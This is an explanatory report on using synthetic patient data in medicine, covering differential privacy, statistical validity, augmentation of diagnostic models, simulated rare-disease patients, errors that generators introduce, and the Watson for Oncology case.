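Programs achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. Suppose our hospital wants to publish that 12 of its 60 patients have seizures. One patient can change the count by at most 1, and the standard method adds noise that averages $1/\varepsilon$ in size. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the published count might be 11 or 13. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it could easily be 2 or 22. The noise would be just as large at a hospital where 12,000 of 60,000 patients have seizures, but it wouldn't matter there. A synthetic table also depends on many counts, which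 have to share the privacy budget. If 100 counts split a budget of 1 equally, each gets noise averaging 100, which is more than our hospital's total number of patients. Better methods use the budget more efficiently, but with only 60 patients, noise large enough to hide any one of them still hides much of what they have in common.

Averages lose accuracy in another way. One patient with an extreme blood test could shift the average a lot, so the program first cuts off values outside a fixed range. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, note that this biases the average and that the bias can't be removed without breaking the privacy guarantee. In a rare disease, the extreme values may be the most informative.

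Software can also fail to provide the intended protection. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which should have kept every patient's protection score above 0.89. Two of the five Texas outliers scored below 0.1. The programs had read each column's range and possible categories from the patients' data without adding noise, so an outlier's presence showed up in the ranges. After the team supplied this information from other sources, most of the outliers had the expected protection.

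Taking the ranges from other data made the synthetic records less accurate. Even a generator without differential privacy produced an average accommodation charge above $200,000, when the real average was about $10,000. Taking the ranges from the patients' own data greatly reduced the error but left three of the five outliers with little protection. A hospital sharing data on a rare disease may have no other data to take the ranges from.

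Stadler and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a diagnostic model would lose. They trained models to sort patients into five levels of mortality risk and tested them on real patients from the following year:

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 source records | Accuracy with 5,000 source records |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 68.0% | 68.9% |
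| Synthetic, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 10$ | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 source records, using synthetic data lowered accuracy by four percentage points, and adding differential privacy lowered it by another six. With 5,000 records, adding differential privacy lowered it by only half a point. A large hospital may find that loss worth accepting for the added privacy, but our hospital has 60 patients. At 1,000 records, conventional anonymisation, which groups categories and removes rare cases, reached 70.5% accuracy, higher than either kind of synthetic data. It protected the outliers it removed but left others badly exposed.

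The loss also depends on the generator. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SYNQP*, mixed heavy noise into simulated diabetes records before fitting three generators to them. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the resulting models' score fell from 0.99 to 0.94 for a copula but from 0.97 to 0.47 for CTGAN. Their way of adding noise isn't standard, so these figures don't correspond to any particular $\varepsilon$ in the formula above.

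Differential privacy works best when the data holder knows how the data will be used. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, after it had proved possible to reconstruct individual records from the 2010 figures. The bureau chose which statistics to keep accurate, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts, and allocated its privacy budget to those. The results still drew substantial criticism, partly because the errors affected some groups more than others. Kulynych and colleagues recommend the same approach for synthetic data in general, and name two generators, MST and AIM, that can guarantee both accuracy and privacy for simple cross-tabulations. They doubt that it can work for the European Health Data Space, where researchers will want to run analyses that nobody can list in advance.

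If the university can give our hospital a definite list of its analyses, the hospital could run them itself and send the results, as Kulynych and colleagues point out.

### Treating synthetic patients as real ones

Researchers who receive a synthetic table will be tempted to analyse it with their usual statistical software, which treats every row as a real patient and so makes the results look too certain. An estimate from a synthetic table contains two random errors. One comes from drawing a limited number of synthetic patients, and the other comes from the limited number of real patients behind them. The software only takes account of the synthetic patients. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, tested a correction that Raab and colleagues had proposed in 2016:

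$$SE_{corrected}=SE_{naive}\sqrt{1+\frac{m}{n}}$$

Here $SE_{naive}$ is the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) that the software reports, $m$ is the number of synthetic patients, and $n$ is the number of real ones. If our hospital generates 60 synthetic patients from 60 real ones, the true standard error is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, times the reported one. A test that should have a 5% false-positive rate would then have a rate of about 17%. If the hospital generates 600 patients from the same 60 real ones, the rate rises to about 55%, so when there is no effect, the university would still be more likely than not to find one.

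Decruyenaere and colleagues checked how well the correction works by treating 45,222 people in a US census dataset as a whole population. They repeatedly sampled 5,000 of them, made a synthetic table of the same size, and calculated 95% confidence intervals. These intervals should contain the population's true value 95% of the time. The table shows how often they did:

| Data | Average age | Effect of age on income |
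|---|---|---|
| Real samples | 96% | 98% |
| Sequential synthesis | 84% | 71% |
| Sequential synthesis, corrected | 95% | 87% |
| CTGAN | 12% | 59% |
| CTGAN, corrected | 13% | 77% |

The correction worked for average age with sequential synthesis but hardly helped with CTGAN. A neural network tuned to match the data as a whole can get any particular average slightly wrong, and these errors shrink too slowly as the source data grow. In a simulated clinical study by the same team, a hundredfold increase in patients should have reduced the random error tenfold, but CTGAN's error in the proportion of patients receiving a therapy fell only about 2.4-fold.

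Synthetic data can also lose real effects. In the same simulation, the therapy affected patients' risk of death, but that effect almost entirely disappeared in CTGAN's synthetic tables, even with 5,000 source records. The simulated data had only five columns, and neural networks may be less suited to such simple tables. The team didn't test diffusion models but expects them to have the same problem.

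*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy. To correct an average, the hospital generates a very large number of synthetic patients, say a million, and compares their average with that of the real patients. If the synthetic average age is 52 and the real one is 50, the hospital subtracts 2 from every synthetic age. A more complicated version works for regression, and both versions made confidence intervals more reliable. But the hospital has to make the adjustment, because only it has the real data, and it has to know which analysis the university will run.

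Noise added for privacy can also create false findings. According to *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024), common significance tests may lose their guaranteed false-positive rate on differentially private medical data. Few researchers check for such problems. In the review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, only 29 studies tested whether the synthetic data preserved statistical relationships found in the real data.

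Synthetic data have sometimes reproduced published trial results. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (*Can synthetic data accurately mimic oncology clinical trials?*, 2023) made synthetic versions of five breast cancer trials by sequential synthesis and repeated each trial's published analysis. In all five, the main effect had the same direction and statistical significance as in the real data, and the synthetic estimate fell within the real data's 95% confidence interval. The risk of membership inference was below the team's threshold of 0.2.

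These results are consistent with the findings about false positives. El Kababji and colleagues compared each synthetic trial with the real one it came from, whereas Decruyenaere and colleagues compared synthetic tables with the truth about a whole population. A synthetic trial can reproduce a published estimate and still give a confidence interval that is too narrow. El Kababji's team also used sequential synthesis, which did much better than CTGAN in the census experiment, and already knew which result it was trying to reproduce. A university looking for something new in our hospital's table would have no published result to compare with, so the hospital would have to check any discovery against the real patients' records before anyone relied on it.

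### Letting researchers use the real records

Kulynych and colleagues recommend controlled access to the real data, instead of synthetic records, when researchers need reliable answers to questions that nobody can list in advance. One way to provide it is a secure research environment, like those of NHS England and the planned European Health Data Space.

Analyses there are as valid as the data allow, but somebody has to build the system, vet the researchers and check everything they want to take out. Researchers have to wait for permission and can use only the computers and software provided. They also see patients' records, so privacy depends partly on their honesty. A trained AI model is especially hard to check before release. Ay and colleagues note that such models can memorise patients' data and leak them later. Staff cannot detect this by reading through millions of numerical weights.

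Under remote querying, researchers send their code to the hospital, which runs it on the real records and returns the results, so the researchers never see a patient's record. But they also can't look at the data to find out why a program crashed or a result looks odd, and the hospital's staff have to do more of the work. Researchers can use synthetic data to prepare the code, as in the Czech registries. *Clinical trial data transparency should match data access to scientific purpose* also recommends synthetic data for teaching.

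Remote querying is also vulnerable to reconstruction. The attacker who worked out the four patients' diagnoses needed only four accurate counts, which could come from either a synthetic table or the hospital's own computer. The hospital therefore has to limit the number of questions, refuse those about very small groups, or add noise. It can still see what people are asking, though, which it can't do once it has released a synthetic table.

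Federated learning, which the drug companies in MELLODDY used, suits researchers who want to train one model on several hospitals' patients. Ay and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of privacy technologies in medicine and found that federated learning improves access to data but is expensive to coordinate. It also assumes that the hospitals can all use much the same model, which is often unrealistic when their patients and records differ.

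The model updates that hospitals share can also leak patient data. Researchers have reconstructed patients' images and records from these updates, mostly when each update was unmasked and came from few patients. Averaging over more patients makes this harder. Hospitals can also encrypt the updates, which takes a lot of computing, or add noise, which reduces accuracy most for small groups of patients.

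Our hospital could try this with the clinic abroad that has 30 patients, but changes calculated from only 30 or 60 people leak information most easily. Masking wouldn't keep the two partners' changes secret from each other, because each could subtract its own from the total to get the other's. For masking to work, they would need at least one more hospital with patients who have the disease.

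## Training diagnostic and predictive models on synthetic patients

A hospital could keep its records in-house and use synthetic patients to improve its own diagnostic model. This avoids much of the privacy problem because the synthetic data never leave the hospital. The synthetic patients are useful if training on them helps the model make fewer mistakes on real people.

### Where an improvement could come from

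If the hospital fitted a generator to its 60 patients' data and added the output to that data, Kulynych and colleagues would call this bootstrapped augmentation. In external augmentation, the generator also draws on other sources, such as another institution's data, a model already trained on a large collection, or written medical knowledge.

Kulynych and colleagues argue that synthetic records can't be expected to help a model with a new population unless the generator brings in relevant information about that population that the training set lacks. A bootstrapped generator has no such information to add. Information theory has a general rule for this, called the data processing inequality:

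$$I(Q;\tilde{S})\le I(Q;S)$$

Here $I(Q;S)$ is how much information the real records $S$ contain about the target population $Q$, and $I(Q;\tilde{S})$ is how much the synthetic records contain. Even a sophisticated generator can't produce records that contain more information about the population than the 60 real ones did.

If a children's clinic wanted to use a model trained on 60 adults, for example, adding 10,000 synthetic adults to the training data might only make the model fit adults more closely. A generator that also used published descriptions of the disease in children might help, if the descriptions were accurate.

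A bootstrapped generator can still help a little with patients like the original 60, because training algorithms don't make perfect use of small datasets. If the three people with the highest sodium levels in the training set all happen to have the disease, a flexible model may learn that high sodium is a sign of it. A generator that blurs such details would probably also produce some people with high sodium and no disease, which would weaken the false rule. Statisticians call this effect regularisation. The hospital could get the same effect more easily by choosing a simpler model or setting the software to penalise complicated ones, so it should try that first.

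### Small tables of patient records

Liu and colleagues tested bootstrapped augmentation on 13 large health datasets, including hospital discharges, birth records and reports of drug side effects. They drew samples of 20 to 50,000 people from each dataset and treated each sample as the only data available. They fitted four generators to each sample (sequential trees, a Bayesian network, CTGAN and a variational autoencoder) and added different amounts of synthetic data. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that combines many small decision trees, and tested it on at least 75,000 held-out real people per dataset. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c statistic, on which guessing scores 0.5.

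Adding synthetic records to the training data often helped when the sample was small, sometimes raising the AUC by more than 0.1. It did little for large samples and sometimes made the model worse. In a simple dataset of insurance claims, the benefit faded at about 650 people. In a dataset of side-effect reports, which has many more categories, it lasted until about 3,000. Models that did badly without synthetic records gained the most, and no generator was consistently the best.

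The team also used seven datasets that were small to begin with, and compared synthetic records with plain resampling, which only adds copies of real records. The table shows the AUCs.

| Dataset | Real records | Real only | With synthetic records | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colposcopy (cervical examination) | 92 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Breast cancer, Portugal | 116 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
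| Breast cancer recurrence | 277 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hot flashes after breast cancer | 360 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Lung cancer surgery | 470 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 600 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Colorectal cancer | 700 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

These gains are probably overstated. For each dataset, the team tried four generators and many amounts of synthetic data, from 7 records to a million, and reported the combination with the highest AUC on the test patients. If 100 attempts each had an independent random error of about 0.03, the best one would look about 0.075 better than it was. The errors here would be strongly correlated because every attempt used the same test patients, so the inflation is smaller.

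The selection also undermines the significance test. The reported p-value of 0.0078 is 1/128, the value this test gives whenever all seven datasets improve. Picking the best of so many attempts makes an improvement likely in every dataset, even if augmentation does nothing. Resampling got only one attempt per dataset.

Much of the same team later ran a better-controlled study, *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026). They cut the same 13 large datasets down to 50 and 350 records. They chose the amount of synthetic data using one set of 10,000 real records and measured performance on another. Besides the four earlier generators, they used three language models, which could draw on outside knowledge from their training text. They also tested a second diagnostic model, TabPFN, a neural network already trained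 on a huge number of artificial tables. It can make predictions from a new table of patients without further training.

| Diagnostic model | Change in AUC from augmentation, 50 real records | Change in AUC from augmentation, 350 real records |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, with records from a language model | +0.076 | +0.008 |
| TabPFN, with synthetic records | +0.009 | +0.001 |

Only the gains for boosted trees were statistically significant. With 50 real records, the trees' AUC was about 0.02 higher when the added synthetic records came from language models than when they came from the other generators, which fits the argument that outside information matters. With the same 50 records, augmentation also made both models' predicted risks more accurate, so that among patients given a 20% risk, for example, the share who had the outcome was closer to 20%.

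For TabPFN, copies of real records worked about as well as the best synthetic ones. The team didn't test copies with boosted trees, so it is unclear how much of the trees' gain came from new information. Boosted-tree software usually requires a minimum number of records in each branch, so with only 50 records, almost any extra rows may let it learn more.

Switching to a better diagnostic model helped more than adding synthetic data to the weaker one. Judging by the average differences, TabPFN alone would score about 0.02 higher with 50 records than boosted trees with their best augmentation. TabPFN also takes only seconds to run, compared with about 12 hours for a language model. So our hospital should probably start with TabPFN and add copies of its records before considering a generator. However, none of the 13 datasets was about a rare disease, and Huet-Dastarac and colleagues warn that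 results may differ for data with very few positive cases.

SMOTE, which interpolates between real patients, is also hard to beat. Kulynych and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which bootstrapped generators roughly matched or only modestly outperformed SMOTE or simple copying.

Another option is to use fewer healthy patients instead of creating synthetic sick ones. *Performance and clinical utility of a new supervised machine-learning pipeline* describes a model for detecting a rare disease caused by changes in the gene NPHP1. The model did poorly until its developers cut the comparison group to 0.41% of its original size, after which it raised very few false alarms.

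### Medical images

Researchers have tested augmentation much more often on images. In their review of 160 imaging studies, Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found that training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. For models that outline a structure such as a tumour, the median Dice score fell by 10.2%. This score measures how well the model's outline $A$ overlaps with the correct outline $B$:

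$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8. A 10.2% fall would lower it to roughly 0.7.

Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the median AUC by 4.0% and the median sensitivity by 5.3%, but the Dice score by only 1.2%. Even these modest gains may be overstated, because only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low overall risk of bias and researchers are less likely to publish a study in which augmentation failed. The studies also differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results statistically, so the medians aren't a reliable forecast for a hospital's own project.

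One of the most informative imaging studies comes from Google and DeepMind. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, wanted diagnostic models that would work in unfamiliar hospitals and serve different groups of patients equally well. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on images labelled with a diagnosis, and on unlabelled images if there are any. For some versions, also supply the hospital or a characteristic of the patient, such as sex.
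2. Generate images evenly across the groups, for example as many of women as of men, while keeping each disease as common as it was in the real data.
3. Train the diagnostic model on real and synthetic images together, adjusting the mix for each task.

They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Real training images | Test in a new place | Change with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer cells in lymph nodes | Labelled images from three hospitals, plus 1.8 million unlabelled ones | Another hospital | Accuracy up 7.7 percentage points |
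| Finding five conditions in chest X-rays | 201,055 X-rays from one US collection | 17,723 X-rays from another US collection | AUC up 5.2%, gap between the sexes down 44.6% |
| Sorting skin photographs into 27 conditions | 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California | 6,639 images from Australia | Sensitivity for four high-risk conditions up 63.5%, gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller |

The skin result is the most striking, but the team had made the problem unusually hard. They removed training images until at most 100 showed patients of the less common sex, and that sex was over-represented in the Australian test set. Repeating the scarce images helped only slightly. The generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so its images carried real information about the target population, as Kulynych and colleagues recommend.

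The lymph-node figure overstates the benefit of synthetic images. The best model was trained with both synthetic images and random colour changes, which imitate the different stains that hospitals use, while the baseline model was trained with neither.

The X-ray result is harder to reconcile with the argument about outside information, because the generator had no images from the second collection. It learned from the same collection as the diagnostic model, plus some X-rays with uncertain diagnoses that the team left out of the diagnostic model's training. Kulynych and colleagues cite the study as an example of a generator that learned from unlabelled images of the target population, but that is true only of the skin task.

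Ktena and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic images makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts. In the first X-ray collection, about half the patients with a partly collapsed lung also had fluid around the lungs. A model could learn to look for the fluid instead of the collapse, which would work badly in the second collection, where the two conditions occurred together much less often. If synthetic images weaken such a shortcut, the model can improve elsewhere by making better use of information already in the training set. A hospital can't count on this, though, because it usually doesn't know which shortcuts its model has learned.

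The skin photographs also show that synthetic images can be useful without being very good. Three dermatologists each looked at 488 synthetic photographs and judged only half clear enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis for that half matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% that dermatologists achieved with real photographs.

The skin dataset had fewer than 50 melanoma cases for training, compared with our hospital's 60 patients. But the generator also learned from thousands of photographs of other skin conditions, and much of what it learned about skin, lighting and camera angles applied to melanoma too. Our hospital's generator would learn less about a metabolic disease from other patients' records.

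### Simulated patients with rare genetic diseases

Simulated patients can make up almost all of a model's training data if the simulation contains enough medical knowledge. The best example is SHEPHERD, which Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few shot learning for phenotype-driven diagnosis of patients with rare genetic diseases*, built to help doctors find the gene behind an unexplained illness. Its training patients come from a rule-based simulator described by Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions*. The simulator creates each patient as follows:

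1. Pick one of 2,134 genetic diseases from Orphanet, along with a gene known to cause it and its listed symptoms.
2. Delete some symptoms at random and replace others with vaguer terms, because doctors' notes are often incomplete or imprecise.
3. Add unrelated symptoms, using insurance claims to determine how common they are at the patient's age.
4. Add misleading genes that a doctor might reasonably suspect, such as genes linked to similar symptoms.

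The team simulated 20 patients for each disease, or 42,680 in total. They compared some of these with 121 real patients, and a classifier told the two groups apart with 94.9% accuracy, mainly by using rare symptom terms. Unless the team balanced the groups first, this accuracy is weak evidence about realism. The comparison had 20 simulated patients for every real one, so always answering "simulated" would have been right 95% of the time.

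SHEPHERD's training starts with a network of about 105,000 genes, symptoms, diseases and biological processes, joined by 1.1 million known links. The model first learns to predict which items are linked. It then learns from the synthetic patients to convert a set of symptoms into a position close to that of the responsible gene. Because every gene in the network has a position, SHEPHERD can suggest a gene even if it didn't cause the disease of any training patient.

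The researchers tested SHEPHERD on 465 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people with illnesses their doctors can't explain. The network's experts had already found the responsible gene for each patient. When SHEPHERD ranked the genes on the experts' shortlists, which averaged 13 genes, it put the right one first for 40% of patients and in the top five for 85%. On longer lists made by software, which averaged 244 genes, it put the right one first for 21% and in the top ten for 48%.

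For this task, the training data also included 146 real patients from a website where families share their cases and 1,431 patient profiles derived from a British and Irish study. For another task, the team trained SHEPHERD on simulated patients alone, and it had to search the 146 website patients for someone with the same faulty gene as a patient from the network. For the 75 patients who had such a match, it ranked one first 11.5% of the time and in the top five 31% of the time. Finding a match is useful because a second patient with the same faulty gene is strong evidence that the gene is responsible.

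HiPhive, a widely used program that relies on similar medical knowledge but doesn't learn from simulated patients, ranked genes about as well as SHEPHERD. On the longer lists, experts would have had 9.4% fewer genes to check with SHEPHERD than with HiPhive. Most of SHEPHERD's benefit therefore probably comes from the medical knowledge, which the simulated patients put into a form that a neural network can learn from.

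That knowledge is incomplete, and the simulated patients don't cover every disease in the network's cohort. The missing diseases include a form of Rett syndrome and a muscle disease called Bethlem myopathy. Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations*, point out that tools built on known links between genes and symptoms are less effective for atypical or newly discovered diseases. Their method, SimPheny, instead compares each new patient with real diagnosed patients. SHEPHERD did fairly well on difficult cases, ranking the responsible gene in its top five for 78% of patients whose symptoms were more than two links away from that gene. But people who remain undiagnosed may be harder to diagnose than the 465 whom the experts eventually diagnosed.

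*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes PhenoBrain, another diagnostic system whose developers also started from medical knowledge. They turned each disease's listed symptoms into one standard case. They then made more cases by blending pairs of these standard cases, much as SMOTE does, or by swapping some symptoms for vaguer or unrelated ones.

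Our hospital could use the same approach if Orphanet has a good entry for the disease. But these simulators produce lists of symptoms and genes, and the hospital wants to detect the disease partly from routine blood tests. Someone would have to add realistic blood results, which might have to come from the same 60 patients.

### Proving that the model has improved

Ktena's team could measure its gains because it had thousands of labelled images from other places, and Huet-Dastarac's team had 10,000 real test records per dataset. A hospital that needs synthetic patients usually has no test data on that scale. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the hospital turns to augmentation when it has too few real cases but needs real cases to find out whether augmentation worked.

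Suppose our hospital keeps 15 of its 60 patients for testing, and the model detects the disease in 12 of them, a measured sensitivity of 80%. The table shows the range of uncertainty around that figure and how slowly it narrows with more patients.

| Real test patients with the disease | Detected | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 55% to 93% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
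| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

The hospital can measure false alarms much more precisely, because it has plenty of patients without the disease.

Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat easier, but 15 are still too few. Suppose the original model detects 10 of the 15, and the augmented model detects the same 10 plus two more. The detection rate rises from 67% to 80%, but if the models were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same model half the time. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the augmented model would have to detect six more patients and miss none that the original detected, for example by going from 9 out of 15 to all 15.

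A realistic gain is much smaller. Suppose that, among patients with the disease, augmentation lets the model detect 8% it would otherwise have missed but makes it miss 3% it would otherwise have detected. The net gain is five percentage points, similar to the median in the imaging review. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, the hospital would need about 340 real test patients with the disease, nearly six times as many as it has.

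The hospital must also choose a generator and how many synthetic patients to add. If it chooses by trying many combinations on its 15 test patients, it will repeat the mistake in Liu and colleagues' small-dataset comparison. Testing on synthetic patients instead would only measure how well the model detects the generator's version of the disease.

Cross-validation, which tests on each of the 60 patients in turn, uses the available data better. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues found that it gave stable enough estimates to choose the amount of synthetic data when no large test set was available. But the hospital can't use it to estimate how well the model works on patients elsewhere. For that, it could test the model on the 30 patients at the clinic abroad. Kulynych and colleagues advise collecting at least a small representative test set before anyone uses an augmented model. A test on 30 patients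 could reveal a serious failure, such as missing most of the clinic's cases, but it couldn't confirm a gain of five points.

Researchers can get around the shortage by cutting a large dataset on a common disease down to 60 patients, augmenting it, and testing the model on the thousands left over. This can show that a method works with 60 patients, but the hospital then has to assume that its own disease behaves similarly. SHEPHERD's developers instead pooled 465 patients with 299 rare diseases. This was enough to show that the model works across rare diseases in general, but most of the diseases affected only one patient in the group, so the test can't show how well SHEPHERD works for any particular disease.

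## Errors that synthetic data carry into medical AI

Suppose 6 of our hospital's 60 patients, or 10%, have the metabolic disease even though a routine enzyme test comes back normal. A generator that favours typical patients might give only 1% of its synthetic patients a normal result, and the hospital trains its diagnostic model on 10,000 of them. Then a real patient arrives with symptoms that suggest a 50% chance of the disease and a normal enzyme test. If 95% of people without the disease also test normal, the patient's true chance of having it is:

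$$\frac{0.5\times0.10}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.95}\approx10\%$$

A model that has learned 1% instead of 10% would estimate a patient's chance at about 1%. If the hospital orders a genetic test whenever the chance is at least 5%, that patient should get one but won't.

The hospital could easily miss the fault beforehand. If it kept 15 of the 60 patients for testing, there is a 16% chance that none would have a normal enzyme result. Even if one or two did, a missed case would look like an ordinary mistake.

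### Lost cases and false relationships

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of loss on chest X-rays. They trained one set of diagnostic models on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on the same 500 real X-rays. Training on synthetic images lowered the AUC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 each for fractures and fluid around the lungs. Spotting these often depends on fine detail, which the generator did not preserve. The team estimates that a fall of this size lowers sensitivity by roughly 5% to 10% for the same number of false alarms. Few of the 500 test patients can have had the rarer conditions, so the figures for those conditions are uncertain.

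A generator can also get the relationships between variables wrong. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, call false or missing associations of this kind "intersectional hallucinations". They give the example of obesity and poverty, which together make diabetes worse. Suppose a complication affects 50% of diabetic patients who are both obese and poor but only 10% of everyone else, and that the four possible groups are equally large. A generator that captures the average effect of each factor but not their combination would produce these rates:

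| Patients | Real risk | Synthetic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither obese nor poor | 10% | 0% |
| Obese only | 10% | 20% |
| Poor only | 10% | 20% |
| Obese and poor | 50% | 40% |

In both datasets, the complication affects 30% of obese patients and 10% of the others, so comparing those two columns would reveal no error. But a clinic that offered extra appointments to patients with a risk above 45% would offer none to the people who need them most.

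Real generators can make larger errors than this. In Decruyenaere and colleagues' simulated study, the therapy's effect on deaths almost vanished from the tables generated by CTGAN. A model trained on those tables to recommend treatments would have had little basis for recommending the therapy.

A simple program can remove medically impossible records, such as one of a patient who left hospital before arriving, or of a four-year-old who has smoked for twenty years. Koul and colleagues recommend such range checks, along with having clinicians look for implausible patterns. Records that are false but possible are harder to catch. When He and colleagues had a model write reports on real X-rays, its hallucination rate was about 20%, meaning that it often reported abnormalities that weren't there. A range check wouldn't remove a false report of fluid around the lungs, because many patients do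 have it. A model trained on such reports could lead to unnecessary scans for healthy people.

### Patients written as stereotypes

Language models that generate synthetic patients tend to exaggerate real differences between groups. In 2024 Zack and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short case descriptions for a range of diseases. Nearly all of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, were Black. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but they make up about 13% of the US population. Even if they were three times as likely as other people to have it, they would account for only about 31% of US patients. A diagnostic model trained on GPT-4's case descriptions could learn to rule out sarcoidosis in patients who aren't Black, who are most of the people with the disease.

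Similar biases can affect the labels. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and varied only the patient's described background. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as wealthy. If a hospital used such a model to label synthetic patients, a model trained on those labels would reproduce these differences as if they were medically justified. The study tested only the models' decisions, so it doesn't settle whether newer models still write stereotyped vignettes.

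A fairly simple remedy for skewed demographics is to have a program draw age, sex and ethnicity from a disease registry before the language model writes anything, much as the NHS England team did with allergies. This corrects the proportion of patients in each group, but the language model could still describe them in stereotyped ways.

### Watson for Oncology

Somebody has to decide the correct diagnosis or treatment for each synthetic patient. If one or two people decide for all of them, the model learns those people's opinions. This happened with Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments.

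In 2012, IBM agreed to have Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, train its Watson program. The fullest account of what went wrong is *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), by the medical news outlet STAT. STAT had seen parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave in June and July 2017.

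According to the slides, the hospital's doctors had devised "synthetic" patients instead of using real ones, and one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer. IBM had chosen the number of cases, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, without advice from statisticians. But John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, said publicly in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

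According to the slides, customers and IBM's medical specialists had found multiple unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carried a warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Other recommendations did not follow national guidelines.

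Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from a system test and did not concern a real patient. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. Morris (2018), writing in Fortune, stated that no patients were harmed, but the slides can't establish that, because they weren't a study of patient outcomes and IBM said 230 hospitals were using the program. A doctor always made the final decision, which probably stopped many bad recommendations. But hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation republished by Scientific American.

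Later research doesn't show whether Watson for Oncology harmed patients either. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the system. Agreement between Watson and doctors ranged from 23.2% in a group of breast cancer patients to 95.8% in a small group with ovarian cancer. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. This doesn't show that following Watson helped, because doctors may have departed from its advice more often for sicker patients. One colorectal cancer study found this pattern, with less agreement and shorter survival in advanced disease.

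The synthetic cases were only partly to blame. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it had first used historical cases, but IBM decided invented ones would work better. The hospital reasoned, sensibly, that old records show what doctors used to do, and cancer treatment changes quickly. It also wanted to include more treatment options than its own patients had received.

Scientific American describes doctors and engineers training Watson to treat bladder cancer. The doctors chose treatments for a series of scenarios, sometimes with little evidence to guide them, and planned to reinforce the lessons later with real cases. Those cases might not have fixed the main problem, which was that Watson was learning the doctors' opinions. The training data would still have included only the treatments that the hospital's doctors preferred, not whether the patients had lived or died.

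Some of Watson's failures were unrelated to synthetic patients. In a Korean study covered in Wu and colleagues' review, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' for 64.2% of patients with advanced colorectal cancer. After insurance began to cover newer drugs, the figure fell to 20.3%, because Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. In China, it recommended breast cancer drugs that regulators hadn't yet approved.

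The synthetic cases made it easier to train a product on very little evidence. A hospital that uses real records has to find 106 patients with ovarian cancer, and their records may include complications nobody would have thought to invent. It is unknown whether a missing complication led to the bevacizumab recommendation. Norden suggested either adding more cases that reflected the hospital's actual practice, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or basing the advice on standard guidelines. A rule that blocked any drug whose label warned against using it in that patient would have been a simpler safeguard.

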